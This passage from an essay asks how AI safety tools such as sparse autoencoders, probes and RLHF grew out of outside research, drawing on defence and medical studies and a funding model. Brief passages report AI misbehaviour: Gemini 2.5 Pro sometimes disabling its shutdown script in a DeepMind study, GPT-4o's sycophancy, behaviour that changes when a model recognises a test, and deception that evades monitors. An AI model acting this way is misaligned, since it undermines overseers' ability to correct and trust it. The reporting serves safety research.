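| Sparse autoencoders | A few learned patterns can describe a patch of a photograph | 1996 | Explaining cells in the visual cortex | 26 | Conjecture, Anthropic, OpenAI and others | A one-step encoder replaced a search; dictionaries grew to millions of entries | Exploring and auditing models |
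| Steering vectors | Arithmetic on word embeddings captures meaning | 2013 | Better word embeddings | 10 | Several groups, some with mixed aims | Direct subtraction of activations; new target behaviours | Checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test |
| Chain of thought | Models answer better after writing out steps | 2021 | Higher test scores | Under 1 | Lanham, then OpenAI and others | Almost nothing, though they added ways to measure it | Watching for cheating and other misconduct |
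| Singular learning theory | A statistical theory of models with redundant parameters | About 2010 | Explaining how such models learn | 13, to a research programme | Timaeus and academic mathematicians | Ways to estimate its quantities in trained networks | Research only |

The date for singular learning theory is the one a commenter gives for Watanabe's first book in the online discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. Some of the mathematics is older.

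All these delays depend on which earlier work counts as the finding. For sparse coding, the delay is 26 years counted from 1996, but less than two counted from when Yun and colleagues applied the method to a transformer. For steering vectors, it is ten years from the arithmetic with "king" and "queen", and about one from Subramani's paper. For RLHF, it is 65 years from the Bradley–Terry model and three from the last of the Akrour papers it builds on. Someone could therefore use the same cases to argue that findings are adopted slowly or quickly, depending on which starting point they choose.

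### Where the hard work lay

The hard part of RLHF was scaling it. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, so choosing the idea took no great insight. But a deep network may need thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, which is more than people can watch. They had to cut the feedback needed by several orders of magnitude, and ended up asking people about less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

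Probes needed more reworking. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed many of the parts. They trace cascades of classifiers to work by Viola and Jones in 2001, and note that text-classification researchers had long taken the highest score over short windows of text. The difficulty was finding a combination that could learn from short prompts and still work on very long ones.

The teams working on sparse autoencoders managed to scale them, but had more trouble choosing a problem that they would solve better than simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple alternatives gave similar results. Steering, by contrast, was an easy method, and its value came from a good choice of what to steer. The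 reworking of singular learning theory is unfinished because nobody yet has a dependable way to measure the learning coefficient in large models.

Chain of thought is an exception to the pattern, because the hard part was keeping the reasoning informative. Natural language autoencoders, the successor to sparse autoencoders, are another, because safety researchers invented much of the method themselves.

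### Three tests of the counterfactual

If people with no safety aim built the same tool, it didn't depend on translators. Sparse autoencoders come close to passing this test. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun and colleagues wanted a dictionary because a probe can only confirm structure that somebody already suspects, and safety researchers later wanted one for the same reason. Yun and colleagues also tried using one entry of their dictionary for BERT, a Google language model, as a detector. The entry responded to "left" used as a verb. A classifier that used only this entry scored 96.5 out of 100 on a measure combining false alarms and missed cases, compared with 96.3 for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

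That test covered one entry and one word, but it shows that academics had the method, the reason for using it and a sensible way to test it before the safety teams started. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their approach resembles Yun's, but they had a different purpose, and their paper begins with the risk that AI systems might deceive people. Academics did not build dictionaries with millions of entries for commercial models, and there is no sign that they were about to.

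Near-simultaneous work is weaker evidence that a tool would have come anyway when all the groups belong to the same community. Conjecture, Cunningham's group and Anthropic published on sparse autoencoders within a year of one another, but all three were following up Anthropic's paper on superposition. The tool therefore didn't depend on any one team, but this is no evidence of what would have happened if none of them had worked on it. The same is true of the similar probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in January 2026.

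The case that RLHF would have come anyway is stronger. Christiano and colleagues describe their work as part of a recent trend towards scaling up ways to learn rewards, and cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that had done this for imitation and for inferring goals from behaviour. Learning rewards from comparisons was an obvious next thing to try.

The second test is whether a company would have paid for the tool anyway. Companies wanted chatbots that follow instructions and models that reason well, so demand for RLHF and written reasoning was strong. They had a strong reason to pay for probes only once they had decided to screen users' requests. It is hard to think of a customer who would have paid for a dictionary of 34 million entries.

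Demand also affects what a tool does. OpenAI trained GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up ratings, which helped make the model sycophantic. A company that had developed RLHF purely to please customers might have relied on such ratings from the start.

The third test is whether people neglected a finding for a long time, and it is the easiest test to misuse. Participants in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* looked for findings that nobody else was close to making. One participant pointed out that this is hard to verify unless people ignored the finding for a long time afterwards, as they did with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. But several scientists then rediscovered those laws independently, so even Mendel may have made little difference to when biologists learned of them.

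The delay should also be measured only from when a tool could have been useful. RLHF came two to four years after the first deep networks to play Atari games, and misuse probes came two to three years after ChatGPT. Singular learning theory had the longest delay by this standard, because deep networks had been in wide use for about a decade when the safety programme began.

One participant nominated the theory as a discovery nobody else was close to making. Another asked whether it was just a different way of talking about how broad the good solutions are. A defender replied that Newton's law of gravitation is, in the same sense, a different way of talking about things falling down. The defender may be right about the mathematics, but that wouldn't make the theory useful for safety. The discussion suggests a better test for a neglected subject, which is to fund it properly and see whether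 major advances follow. Timaeus's backers have tried this on a small scale, with modest results so far.

### Never, later or in another form

The next table orders the cases by how strong the evidence is that the basic method would have come without translators, strongest first.

| Case | Most likely outcome without translators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Readable reasoning on the same schedule, with much less measurement of it | Companies developed it to improve performance |
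| Steering vectors | The method at about the same time, with other targets | Subramani's group had a version in 2022, and the later recipe is simpler |
| RLHF | The method a few years later at most | Others were scaling similar methods, and chatbots created demand |
| Sparse autoencoders | Small dictionaries on schedule, very large ones much later or never | Academics built small ones, but had no evident reason to build large ones |
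| Linear probes | Cheap monitors later, perhaps for other kinds of content | Reusing activations saves money, but every team that built a misuse probe drew on safety work |
| Singular learning theory | Scattered academic papers | Academics had started, but few people were working on it |

None of the six methods is a clear case of something that would never have come without safety researchers. Some of the uses are better candidates, such as steering a model to test whether its perfect score on a safety test can be trusted, or publishing a measure that shows a model's reasoning becoming less informative.

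A delay can be a large loss even if the tool would have come eventually. A participant in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* imagines a field with one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year and each depending on the one before. Making one discovery a year early brings all the later ones forward too, so the world is $1 billion better off in every following year. The gain shrinks if the next step has to wait for something else. Debate, one of the methods Christiano hoped to build on RLHF, needed much larger models than he had expected, so part of the head start was of little use.

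Without safety researchers, probes would most plausibly still have been developed, but in a form unsuited to safety. A company without such researchers might well have trained them to catch whatever embarrassed it or annoyed advertisers. Such a probe would use the same arithmetic but miss a carefully worded request for help with a cyberattack. This is a guess, since no company has run the experiment, but in every case where the method would have come anyway, a commercial version would most likely have lacked the target the translators chose.

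### What the choice of cases hides

Five of the six cases are on the list because they led to tools, so the list makes turning findings into tools look more reliable than it is. Studies of medicine and weapons research have had the same problem.

Failures are also hard to find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported Google DeepMind's disappointing 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders in an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Many teams would have reported nothing. Companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

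Six cases would be too few to give a reliable success rate even if they had been a fair sample. If five of six randomly drawn findings had become tools, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 36 per cent to more than 99 per cent. These six also come from a narrow range of research. Four concern what happens inside a network, and none concerns robustness, Leech's classic example of academic help with safety.

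A fair sample would start from findings instead of tools. Researchers could draw papers on neural networks at random from the main conferences of 2016, then check whether a safety team ever tried to use each paper's findings and what came of the attempt. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a tool. They would also need a lot of papers, because if one paper in 200 leads to a tool, a sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none.

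An easier method would be to follow every project that a funder or training programme supported in a given year, including those that never produced a paper. That would show how often attempts to turn a finding into a safety tool succeed, but it would miss findings that nobody tried to use. Researchers could learn how many tools need an outside finding by listing the safety methods in developers' published reports on their models and tracing each one to its origin. Some would turn out to have started inside the safety community.

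### The reinvention complaint

In the histories above, safety researchers did a good deal of reworking, but some language researchers think safety researchers get too much credit. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two communities came to study the insides of language models separately. Language researchers had a popular workshop on this from 2018. Many safety-minded researchers entered the field after 2021, often from outside language research or outside machine learning altogether. They called their work mechanistic interpretability.

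Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image-recognition networks. It distinguished his work from that of most other researchers in that area, who were trying to show which pixels had influenced an answer. Language researchers, however, were already using probes, studying single neurons and editing activations to see what changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the work that mechanistic interpretability researchers later did on language models as a direct continuation of the existing field.

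Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints that newer work overlooks earlier research. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the survey of probing classifiers, called Zou and colleagues' paper on controlling models through their activations important but complained that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations with those from another input to see what they affect. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020. They also found that popular introductions often start their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer might never hear of the earlier work.

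Safety researchers and language researchers neglected each other. Until mid-2023, safety researchers shared most of this work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know the safety community existed.

Safety researchers can reply that speed and purpose matter more than who was first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The history of sparse autoencoders offers some support for the point about speed. Conjecture described *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* as preliminary and incomplete, and said it released the work quickly so that others could start using the method.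 Cunningham's group built on it within a year. Purpose mattered too, since dozens of papers on probes had not produced a misuse monitor. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newcomers with the field's sudden popularity, and with work on pairs of cooperating components that went beyond what language researchers had done.

This is a good reason to skip a conference, but a weaker one for not reading the literature, which takes only days. The AI professor David Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Someone who believes that is unlikely to look for earlier work by strangers.

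Translators seem to scan the literature well when they have a precise technical problem. Conjecture's researchers, for example, were slightly surprised that such a simple autoencoder recovered the features they had planted in artificial data. But they traced the approach back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and found a textbook proof that a penalty of this kind can recover such features.

Safety researchers were slower to heed warnings. Language researchers had learned by 2019 not to trust a probe's accuracy without a good baseline. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. If safety researchers had read the earlier work sooner, they might have compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes before the companies built their largest ones.

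Reinvention also complicates the case for undirected research. If safety researchers can arrive at a method without having read the original paper, the tool may not have depended on that paper. This holds only if they worked independently of it, and ideas also spread through courses, software and conversation, so researchers can rely on a paper they have never read. Papers that warn of a mistake are harder to do without, because a team that hasn't read about the mistake usually has to make it before learning to avoid it.

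## What studies of medicine and weapons research found

Researchers in defence and medicine have tried since the 1960s to measure where useful inventions come from. Most started with successful inventions and traced their origins, which has the same weakness as starting from AI tools already in use. A few started with promising findings and tracked what came of them.

### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since the Second World War. For Project Hindsight, teams of military scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons and other equipment, from a howitzer to the Minuteman II nuclear missile, with their predecessors. When a new design used knowledge that the old one hadn't, the team asked the design's engineers where they had got the idea, then asked the person they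 named the same question, and so on until they found whoever had thought of it.

The teams documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work of examining or testing it. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), 91 per cent were research in technology and 9 per cent were research in science. In 98 per cent of the scientific events, the scientist had mainly been responding to a known practical problem. That leaves one or two of the 710 events that came from curiosity alone.

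Most of the advances were small. In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article, Sherwin and Isenson, two of the project's leaders, attribute the improvement in weapons largely to the combined effect of many innovations, only 10 per cent of which existed when the earlier weapon was designed. The teams gave every event in a weapon the same weight, reasoning that a transistor is little use in a missile's computer if the other components are too bulky or unreliable. This is sensible engineering, but it hides differences in importance. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something, and the transistor was part of one of them. Yet an event in its development counted the same as a better way of making steel for a gun barrel.

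The project's first conclusions alarmed the government's main supporters of basic science. An early draft said that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that, after other agencies objected, the Defense Department had rewritten the passage to say that science had contributed most when directed at a need.

### The reply from the National Science Foundation

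The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned its own study. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

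The researchers sorted the important events behind each innovation into three classes. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, which sought knowledge without special regard for its use. About 20 per cent were mission-oriented research, which sought information for a particular application, and about 10 per cent were development work, which produced prototypes and designs.

The researchers could look back as far as they wanted, and some events dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites starts with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895, continues with research on telephones, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. A 20-year limit would have excluded more than the first three decades of that history.

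### Why the two counts disagree

Critics of Hindsight mostly objected that it did not look back far enough. Its teams seldom went back beyond 1945, and several of the weapons entered development in the 1950s, so the period studied was often little more than a decade. The TRACES figures can be used to estimate how much this matters. In TRACES, 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. The table applies a 20-year limit to every 100 events, assuming all the development work came within the last 20 years.

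| Kind of research | All events | Events in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mission | 70 | 21 |
| Mission-oriented | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 |
| Non-mission share | 70% | 49% |

With a ten-year limit and the same assumption about development, the non-mission share falls to about 37 per cent. A short look-back therefore makes curiosity-driven research look much less important, but it can't explain the whole drop from 70 per cent to almost nothing, so other differences between the studies must explain the rest.

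The studies differed in the inventions they chose. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with an earlier one of the same type and counted only what was new, so they left out any science that both versions relied on, however essential. *Project HINDSIGHT* acknowledges that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events. The TRACES researchers chose inventions that were new in kind, which probably depend more on new science than improvements to existing weapons do. They also stopped at each invention's first introduction, whereas Hindsight continued through the engineering that followed. About 60 per cent of the events for Minuteman II took place after its development had started.

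Hindsight and TRACES also defined their categories of research differently. If a university physicist with a Navy grant studied how bubbles form around propellers, Hindsight's teams would probably have called the work directed research, because it belonged to a programme with a military purpose. A TRACES researcher might have called it non-mission research, based on what the physicist wanted to know. Each TRACES team had a good deal of discretion in classifying its own events.

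Both sponsors got the answer that suited them, but Hindsight's at least passed a consistency test, in which two teams studied the same torpedo separately. One team traced almost 40 per cent more events than the other and found about 90 per cent of the other team's events. The funding sources and kinds of organisation were much the same in both samples. This shows that Hindsight's method was fairly reliable for the question it was meant to answer. But the final report says the study cannot support a valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events happened before the period it covered.

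### Heart and lung medicine

The best-known study in medicine is *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, which Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published in 1976. They asked specialists to vote on the most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart and lungs, and took the top ten, including open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they then chose 529 key articles that had made these advances possible.

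They classified 41 per cent of the articles as not clinically oriented, meaning that the authors had expressed no interest in a medical problem. They classified 62 per cent as basic research, meaning that the authors had tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as describing it. At least 21 per cent of the articles were therefore basic research with a clinical aim. A doctor who investigates why a patient's blood pressure is high, for example, is doing basic research by this definition. This makes the 41 per cent a better measure of how much curiosity-driven research contributed, and it is still far higher than any comparable figure in Hindsight.

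Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then designed another method, in which they surveyed experts to choose five major advances and used publication databases to trace and classify the research behind them. By this measure, between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic, and the research came about 17 years before the advances.

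The new figure doesn't refute the old one, because the field, the tracing method and the way of classifying research all changed. Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into the new figure. Their stronger finding is that nobody can check the 62 per cent. People often cited Comroe and Dripps's study in support of more money for basic research, and British research councils' spending on it rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues doubt that the study directly caused the rise. It still had defenders in 2010, when the advocacy group Speaking of Research published *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”*, a reply to a critic who had attacked the study in a panel discussion.

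### Following findings forwards

Tracing back from successes can't show how many findings led nowhere. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis instead traced findings forward. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading science journals for articles that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by 2002.

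Twenty-seven of the findings had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and 19 of those had led to a trial with a positive result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors widely used only one of the five. The findings' authors had already seen a medical use and said so in a prominent journal, so the rate for findings in general must be lower.

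The best predictor of progress was a connection with industry. Findings with an author from a company moved towards clinical use about eight times as fast as the others, with a margin of error from three to 19 times. This fits the idea that findings need somebody with the means and motive to develop them. But companies also choose the findings that look easiest to turn into products, so the company authors may have been working on findings that were already more promising.

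A 2008 follow-up, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, measured how long success takes. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took 32 treatments reported as effective in very widely cited clinical studies and looked up when each substance or device was first described or patented. The median gap between that date and the widely cited study was 24 years. Since the 2003 study followed its findings for only about 20 years, some of the apparent failures may have been slow successes. The researchers' partial answer was that findings without a published human study after ten years seldom got any further.

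Both studies counted treatments. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat instead counted patents, which appear sooner and in larger numbers. They examined more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health made over 27 years. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited, so most of the practical influence came through other people reading the research. Grants for basic and applied research were about equally likely to produce an article that a patent cited.

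This result is the most useful one here for a funder because it comes from a whole population of grants rather than a handful of famous inventions. But a patent can cite an article that made no difference to the invention, and few patents lead to a useful product. The agency also exists to improve health and chose even its basic projects with that in mind, so we can learn little from the result about research driven by curiosity alone.

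### Joining separate findings

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that a person can make a medical discovery by reading. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, published in 1986, he compared two sets of articles that did not cite each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and vessels that tighten too readily. Nobody had published the obvious inference that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

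In Swanson's method, a researcher starts with a problem, C, and lists the conditions that accompany it, B. The researcher then searches other literature for anything, A, that changes those conditions, and checks whether anyone has already connected A with C. Swanson used this method to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people with the ordinary form of the syndrome tolerate cold, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease. In 1988 Swanson used the same method to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine.

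Sparse autoencoders are a fairly close parallel in AI. Researchers who knew both the superposition hypothesis and Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding of images could see that sparse coding might solve the problem of superposition.

Most possible connections between papers are worthless. A thousand papers can be paired in 499,500 ways, and somebody has to judge which pairs deserve an experiment. Swanson reduced the number by starting from a definite problem. This approach favours researchers who already know what they need, and it suggests that a list of well-described unsolved safety problems would help researchers search the literature.

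### Knowing enough to borrow

Judging a borrowed idea takes expertise. In their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research not only produces new knowledge but also makes the company better at recognising, understanding and using knowledge from outside. They called this ability absorptive capacity, and thought it depended mostly on what the company's people already knew about related subjects.

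Their model, slightly simplified, is

K = M + γ(S + T)

K is the knowledge the company gains, M is its own research, S is what leaks out of its competitors' research, and T is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The fraction γ is absorptive capacity, which rises with M. As an invented example, let S + T be 100 units and let γ be M / (M + 40). A company that does 10 units of research absorbs a fifth of the outside knowledge and gains 30 units in all. If it does 20 units, it absorbs a third and gains about 53, so the extra 10 units of research bring in about 13 more from outside. A company that does no research gains nothing, even though the same 100 units are publicly available.

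Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea with data on 1,719 business units of American companies. The risk that competitors will copy their results should discourage companies from doing research, but absorptive capacity gives them a reason to do it anyway. Cohen and Levinthal found that companies generally spent more on their own research when their industry relied on basic sciences such as physics and chemistry than when it relied on applied sciences, whose findings are easier to use. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because they measured spending, not what the companies learned.

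Hindsight found that more than 85 per cent of its technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Ideas usually passed from science to engineering through personal contact. Half the contributors had more than 16 years of professional experience, and more than half had worked for at most one previous employer, so they knew their organisation's problems well. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that research is most likely to be used where four things exist together: somebody who recognises a need, educated people with ideas, money, and good communication with the eventual users.

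A team of longtime insiders is good at seeing what would be useful, but its members can share a mistaken view of what will work. In several important scientific cases, colleagues in the same field thought the approach that later succeeded was a poor one, and the researcher had to leave the group and find money elsewhere.

### What carries over to machine learning

The success rates from medicine don't apply to AI safety research. A drug that works in a dish may do nothing in a person, or may poison them, and it takes years of trials to find out. Safety researchers can test a borrowed idea directly on the kind of model they want to make safer, sometimes within an afternoon, as with steering vectors. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, as in the 2003 study, a team needs 14 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt takes one researcher three months, 14 attempts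 would take one person three and a half years, whereas in drug development they could take a large company decades.

The lags are also shorter in the AI cases, so a 20-year look-back would miss little. Counting only the 20 years before each tool's first safety use would keep the earliest finding in five of the six cases and lose only Olshausen and Field's work on the visual cortex. A five-year limit would keep the earliest finding only for chain of thought. A funder who judges research by what proves useful within a single grant would see about as little of the value of earlier findings as the Hindsight team did.

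Safety tools don't go through clinical trials. This saves years, but it also means that no regulator or agreed test decides whether a tool works before a company relies on it. Being in use is a much lower standard than being licensed, so the five safety tools out of six that came into use can't be compared with the five treatments out of 101 that were licensed. Clinical trials also expose failures that people might otherwise miss in their enthusiasm. An early comparison with linear probes could have done this for sparse autoencoders with little effort. Safety tools also have to work on new models every few months, whereas a drug licensed in 1985 still acts on much the same human body. Monitoring of written reasoning, for example, worked less well on one OpenAI model than on the one before it.

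The same dispute over definitions applies to the AI cases, because the undirected findings behind them came from two kinds of work. Alain and Bengio, Olshausen and Field, and Watanabe mainly wanted to understand something. The researchers behind preference-based learning, word embeddings and chain of thought wanted systems that worked better, and Hindsight's teams would have called their work directed research or technology. So only three of the six cases are evidence for funding curiosity-driven research. The other three show that safety researchers can also borrow from ordinary engineering, which companies already have good reason to fund.

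## Funding the science or funding the people who repurpose it

A funder with $10 million to give away needs to know what the money would add, and it might add very little even to science that has mattered a great deal. The funder doesn't need to settle how much credit science deserves, which the histories of medicine and weapons research leave open.

### What another $10 million would buy

A rough formula for the safety tools that come out of machine learning research each year is

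tools = findings × share examined × chance of success

The share examined is the fraction of new findings that translators look at seriously. The chance of success is the probability that an examined finding becomes a usable tool. Suppose there are 10,000 new findings a year, the share examined is 2 per cent and the chance of success is 0.5 per cent. Translators would then look at 200 findings a year and produce one tool.

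If the science costs $10 billion a year, another $10 million a year would pay for ten more findings. If translators examine 2 per cent of those too, they would produce one extra tool every thousand years. But if all the scanning and reworking costs $10 million a year, spending the extra $10 million there instead would let translators examine 400 findings a year rather than 200, and produce two tools rather than one.

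The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the sizes of the two budgets. A one per cent increase in either activity yields one per cent more tools, but it costs $100 million for science and $100,000 for scanning. If the budget sizes were reversed, the same formula would imply that an extra dollar produces more tools when spent on science.

Real spending looks lopsided. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on applying simple interpretability tools, such as probes and steering, to concrete safety problems. Leech's lower estimate of the number of academics working on AI was 84,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one kind of repurposing work against a whole academic field. But even if twenty times as many people repurposed findings for safety, the academics would outnumber them by at least 70 to one.

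### Where the formula misleads

Translators start with the most promising findings, so the second 200 will be worse than the first. If each is a tenth as likely to yield a tool, doubling the scanning adds 0.1 tools instead of one, which is still a hundred times what the science money would add. The two uses of money would add the same number of tools only if the chance per finding fell to one in 200,000.

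If translators already find every usable result, more scanning adds nothing. Doubling it would therefore add at most one extra tool and possibly none. Anthropic and Google DeepMind built nearly identical probes, which is one sign of crowding.

A careful funder could also get more for its money than the average cost of science suggests, because companies pay for research that improves their products and neglect some that would help with safety. At $1 million a finding, as in the example, $10 million buys ten findings. If all ten are relevant enough for translators to examine, and each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tool, the expected gain is half a tool. That would make science competitive with scanning, but only if the funder chooses a subject whose findings are ten times as likely as usual to become tools. Timaeus's backers made this kind of bet on singular learning theory.

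A funder also cannot cleanly separate science from repurposing, because people judge borrowed ideas better when they do related research themselves, as Cohen and Levinthal argued about companies. If a team spends all its $10 million on examining 200 findings but has lost touch with research, so that each finding has only a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a tool, it should expect 0.2 tools. If it instead spends half the money on its own experiments, and that restores the chance to 0.5 per cent, it can examine only 100 findings but should expect 0.5 tools. A good translation budget will therefore include some money for research.

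The formula also gives every tool the same value, but people who defend curiosity-driven research are usually thinking of rare results like Newton's mechanics. Suppose one finding in 10,000 is worth 1,000 ordinary tools and spreads without help from translators. Ten more findings are then worth one ordinary tool on average (10 × 0.0001 × 1,000), as much as doubling the scanning could add at best.

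Much of the disagreement about funding curiosity-driven research is about whether some findings can be used for safety with almost no adaptation, and whether a grant would cause them. If both are true, and nobody can recognise such findings in advance, a funder should choose able people and let them choose the subject, without asking for a theory of change. Chain of thought comes closest of the six cases, because it spread with almost no adaptation. But companies paid for that work, and safety funding would hardly have changed when it arrived.

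Ngo worries that much of the safety field no longer tries for results on this scale. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he complained of a "marginalist" outlook, in which researchers look for modest reductions in risk and never attempt the science that might solve the problem. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both can be right, because a few large discoveries could account for much of the value even if most visible progress is incremental. But a funder can check whether incremental work is succeeding, and usually can't tell whether a breakthrough is on its way.

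### Curiosity with a time limit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants researchers to start in a setting that resembles future AI systems in some important way and follow their curiosity for a fixed period. At the end, they try to show that what they learned helps with a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal. The team looks for signs of success within two weeks. It recommends extending a project without a proxy task at most once, and setting a time limit on the extension.

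Its own study of shutdown shows why it also advises trying simple methods first. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when they asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

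A rule like this would probably have saved money on sparse autoencoders. Applied strictly, it would also have ended work on singular learning theory long before anyone could estimate a learning coefficient for a large network. The DeepMind team allows longer time limits for work that takes longer to produce results, and its members disagree about how much basic science to support. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates whatever looks interesting and uses objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind team considers this approach unusually successful there, but thinks few others could copy it.

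*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a measurable score will crowd out understanding whenever researchers try to pursue both. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which can invent details and don't show which part of an activation led to which words. But the teams working on sparse autoencoders suffered from a badly chosen score, and measuring nothing wouldn't have helped them. The harder problem is choosing a score that drops when the tool fails. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

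### Science chosen for the gaps it would fill

A funder can also choose basic research by asking what is missing from a system's safety case. This is the engineering term for an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In the United States, nuclear reactor designers have to show that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They can attempt the calculation because they know from nuclear physics how the parts behave.

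Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a very capable AI system, but trying to make one shows what we still need to learn. For example, a developer's safety argument that relies on monitoring the model's chain of thought fails if the model can plan something harmful without writing anything down. How much a network can work out internally, and how that changes with its design, is a basic scientific question whose answer a developer would use immediately.

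The political scientist Donald Stokes called this kind of research use-inspired. His model was Louis Pasteur, who studied fundamental questions about microbes while trying to solve practical problems. In the formula, a known gap should raise both the share of findings that translators examine and their chance of success. But people can list gaps only in arguments they have already thought of. In 1996, no list of gaps in AI safety would have led a funder to fund Olshausen and Field.

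### Ngo on borrowed concepts

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that alignment researchers were mistaken to spend so long restating their concepts in terms that mainstream machine learning researchers would accept. He thinks this wasted time and sometimes left the alignment researchers more confused. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of basic concepts a community uses to describe its subject. Alignment researchers were discussing AI systems that understand their own situation, or that follow instructions in ordinary language, when most machine learning researchers thought of a goal as a reward function. Ngo thinks language models have shown that the alignment researchers' concepts were better.

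He blames funders for part of this, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which pushed for engagement with the mainstream. He also blames himself, and now thinks less of a paper he wrote for that purpose. He concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and more familiar with existing literature. He is also less sure about one example, Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", because restating the idea seems to have led to interesting experiments.

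His complaint is about alignment ideas recast as machine learning, so it isn't a direct criticism of the translators in the six cases, who put machine learning findings to use in alignment. But it does show that the formula leaves out where the safety problem comes from. The steering check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took its arithmetic from research on word embeddings, but the worry behind it came from people thinking about alignment. A funder who paid only for findings and for scanning would have had the arithmetic without a reason to use it.

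Ngo believes that most people now producing new concepts work outside the organisations with most of the money and jobs. One of his examples is studying models in terms of the personas they adopt. The commenter leogao was still not convinced that this had produced anything of value. OpenAI researchers found a villain-like persona in GPT-4o, which suggests the concept is useful, though they didn't start from a theory of personas. On this evidence, some conceptual work deserves funding, but it is hard to tell in advance which.

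### The risk of speeding up AI

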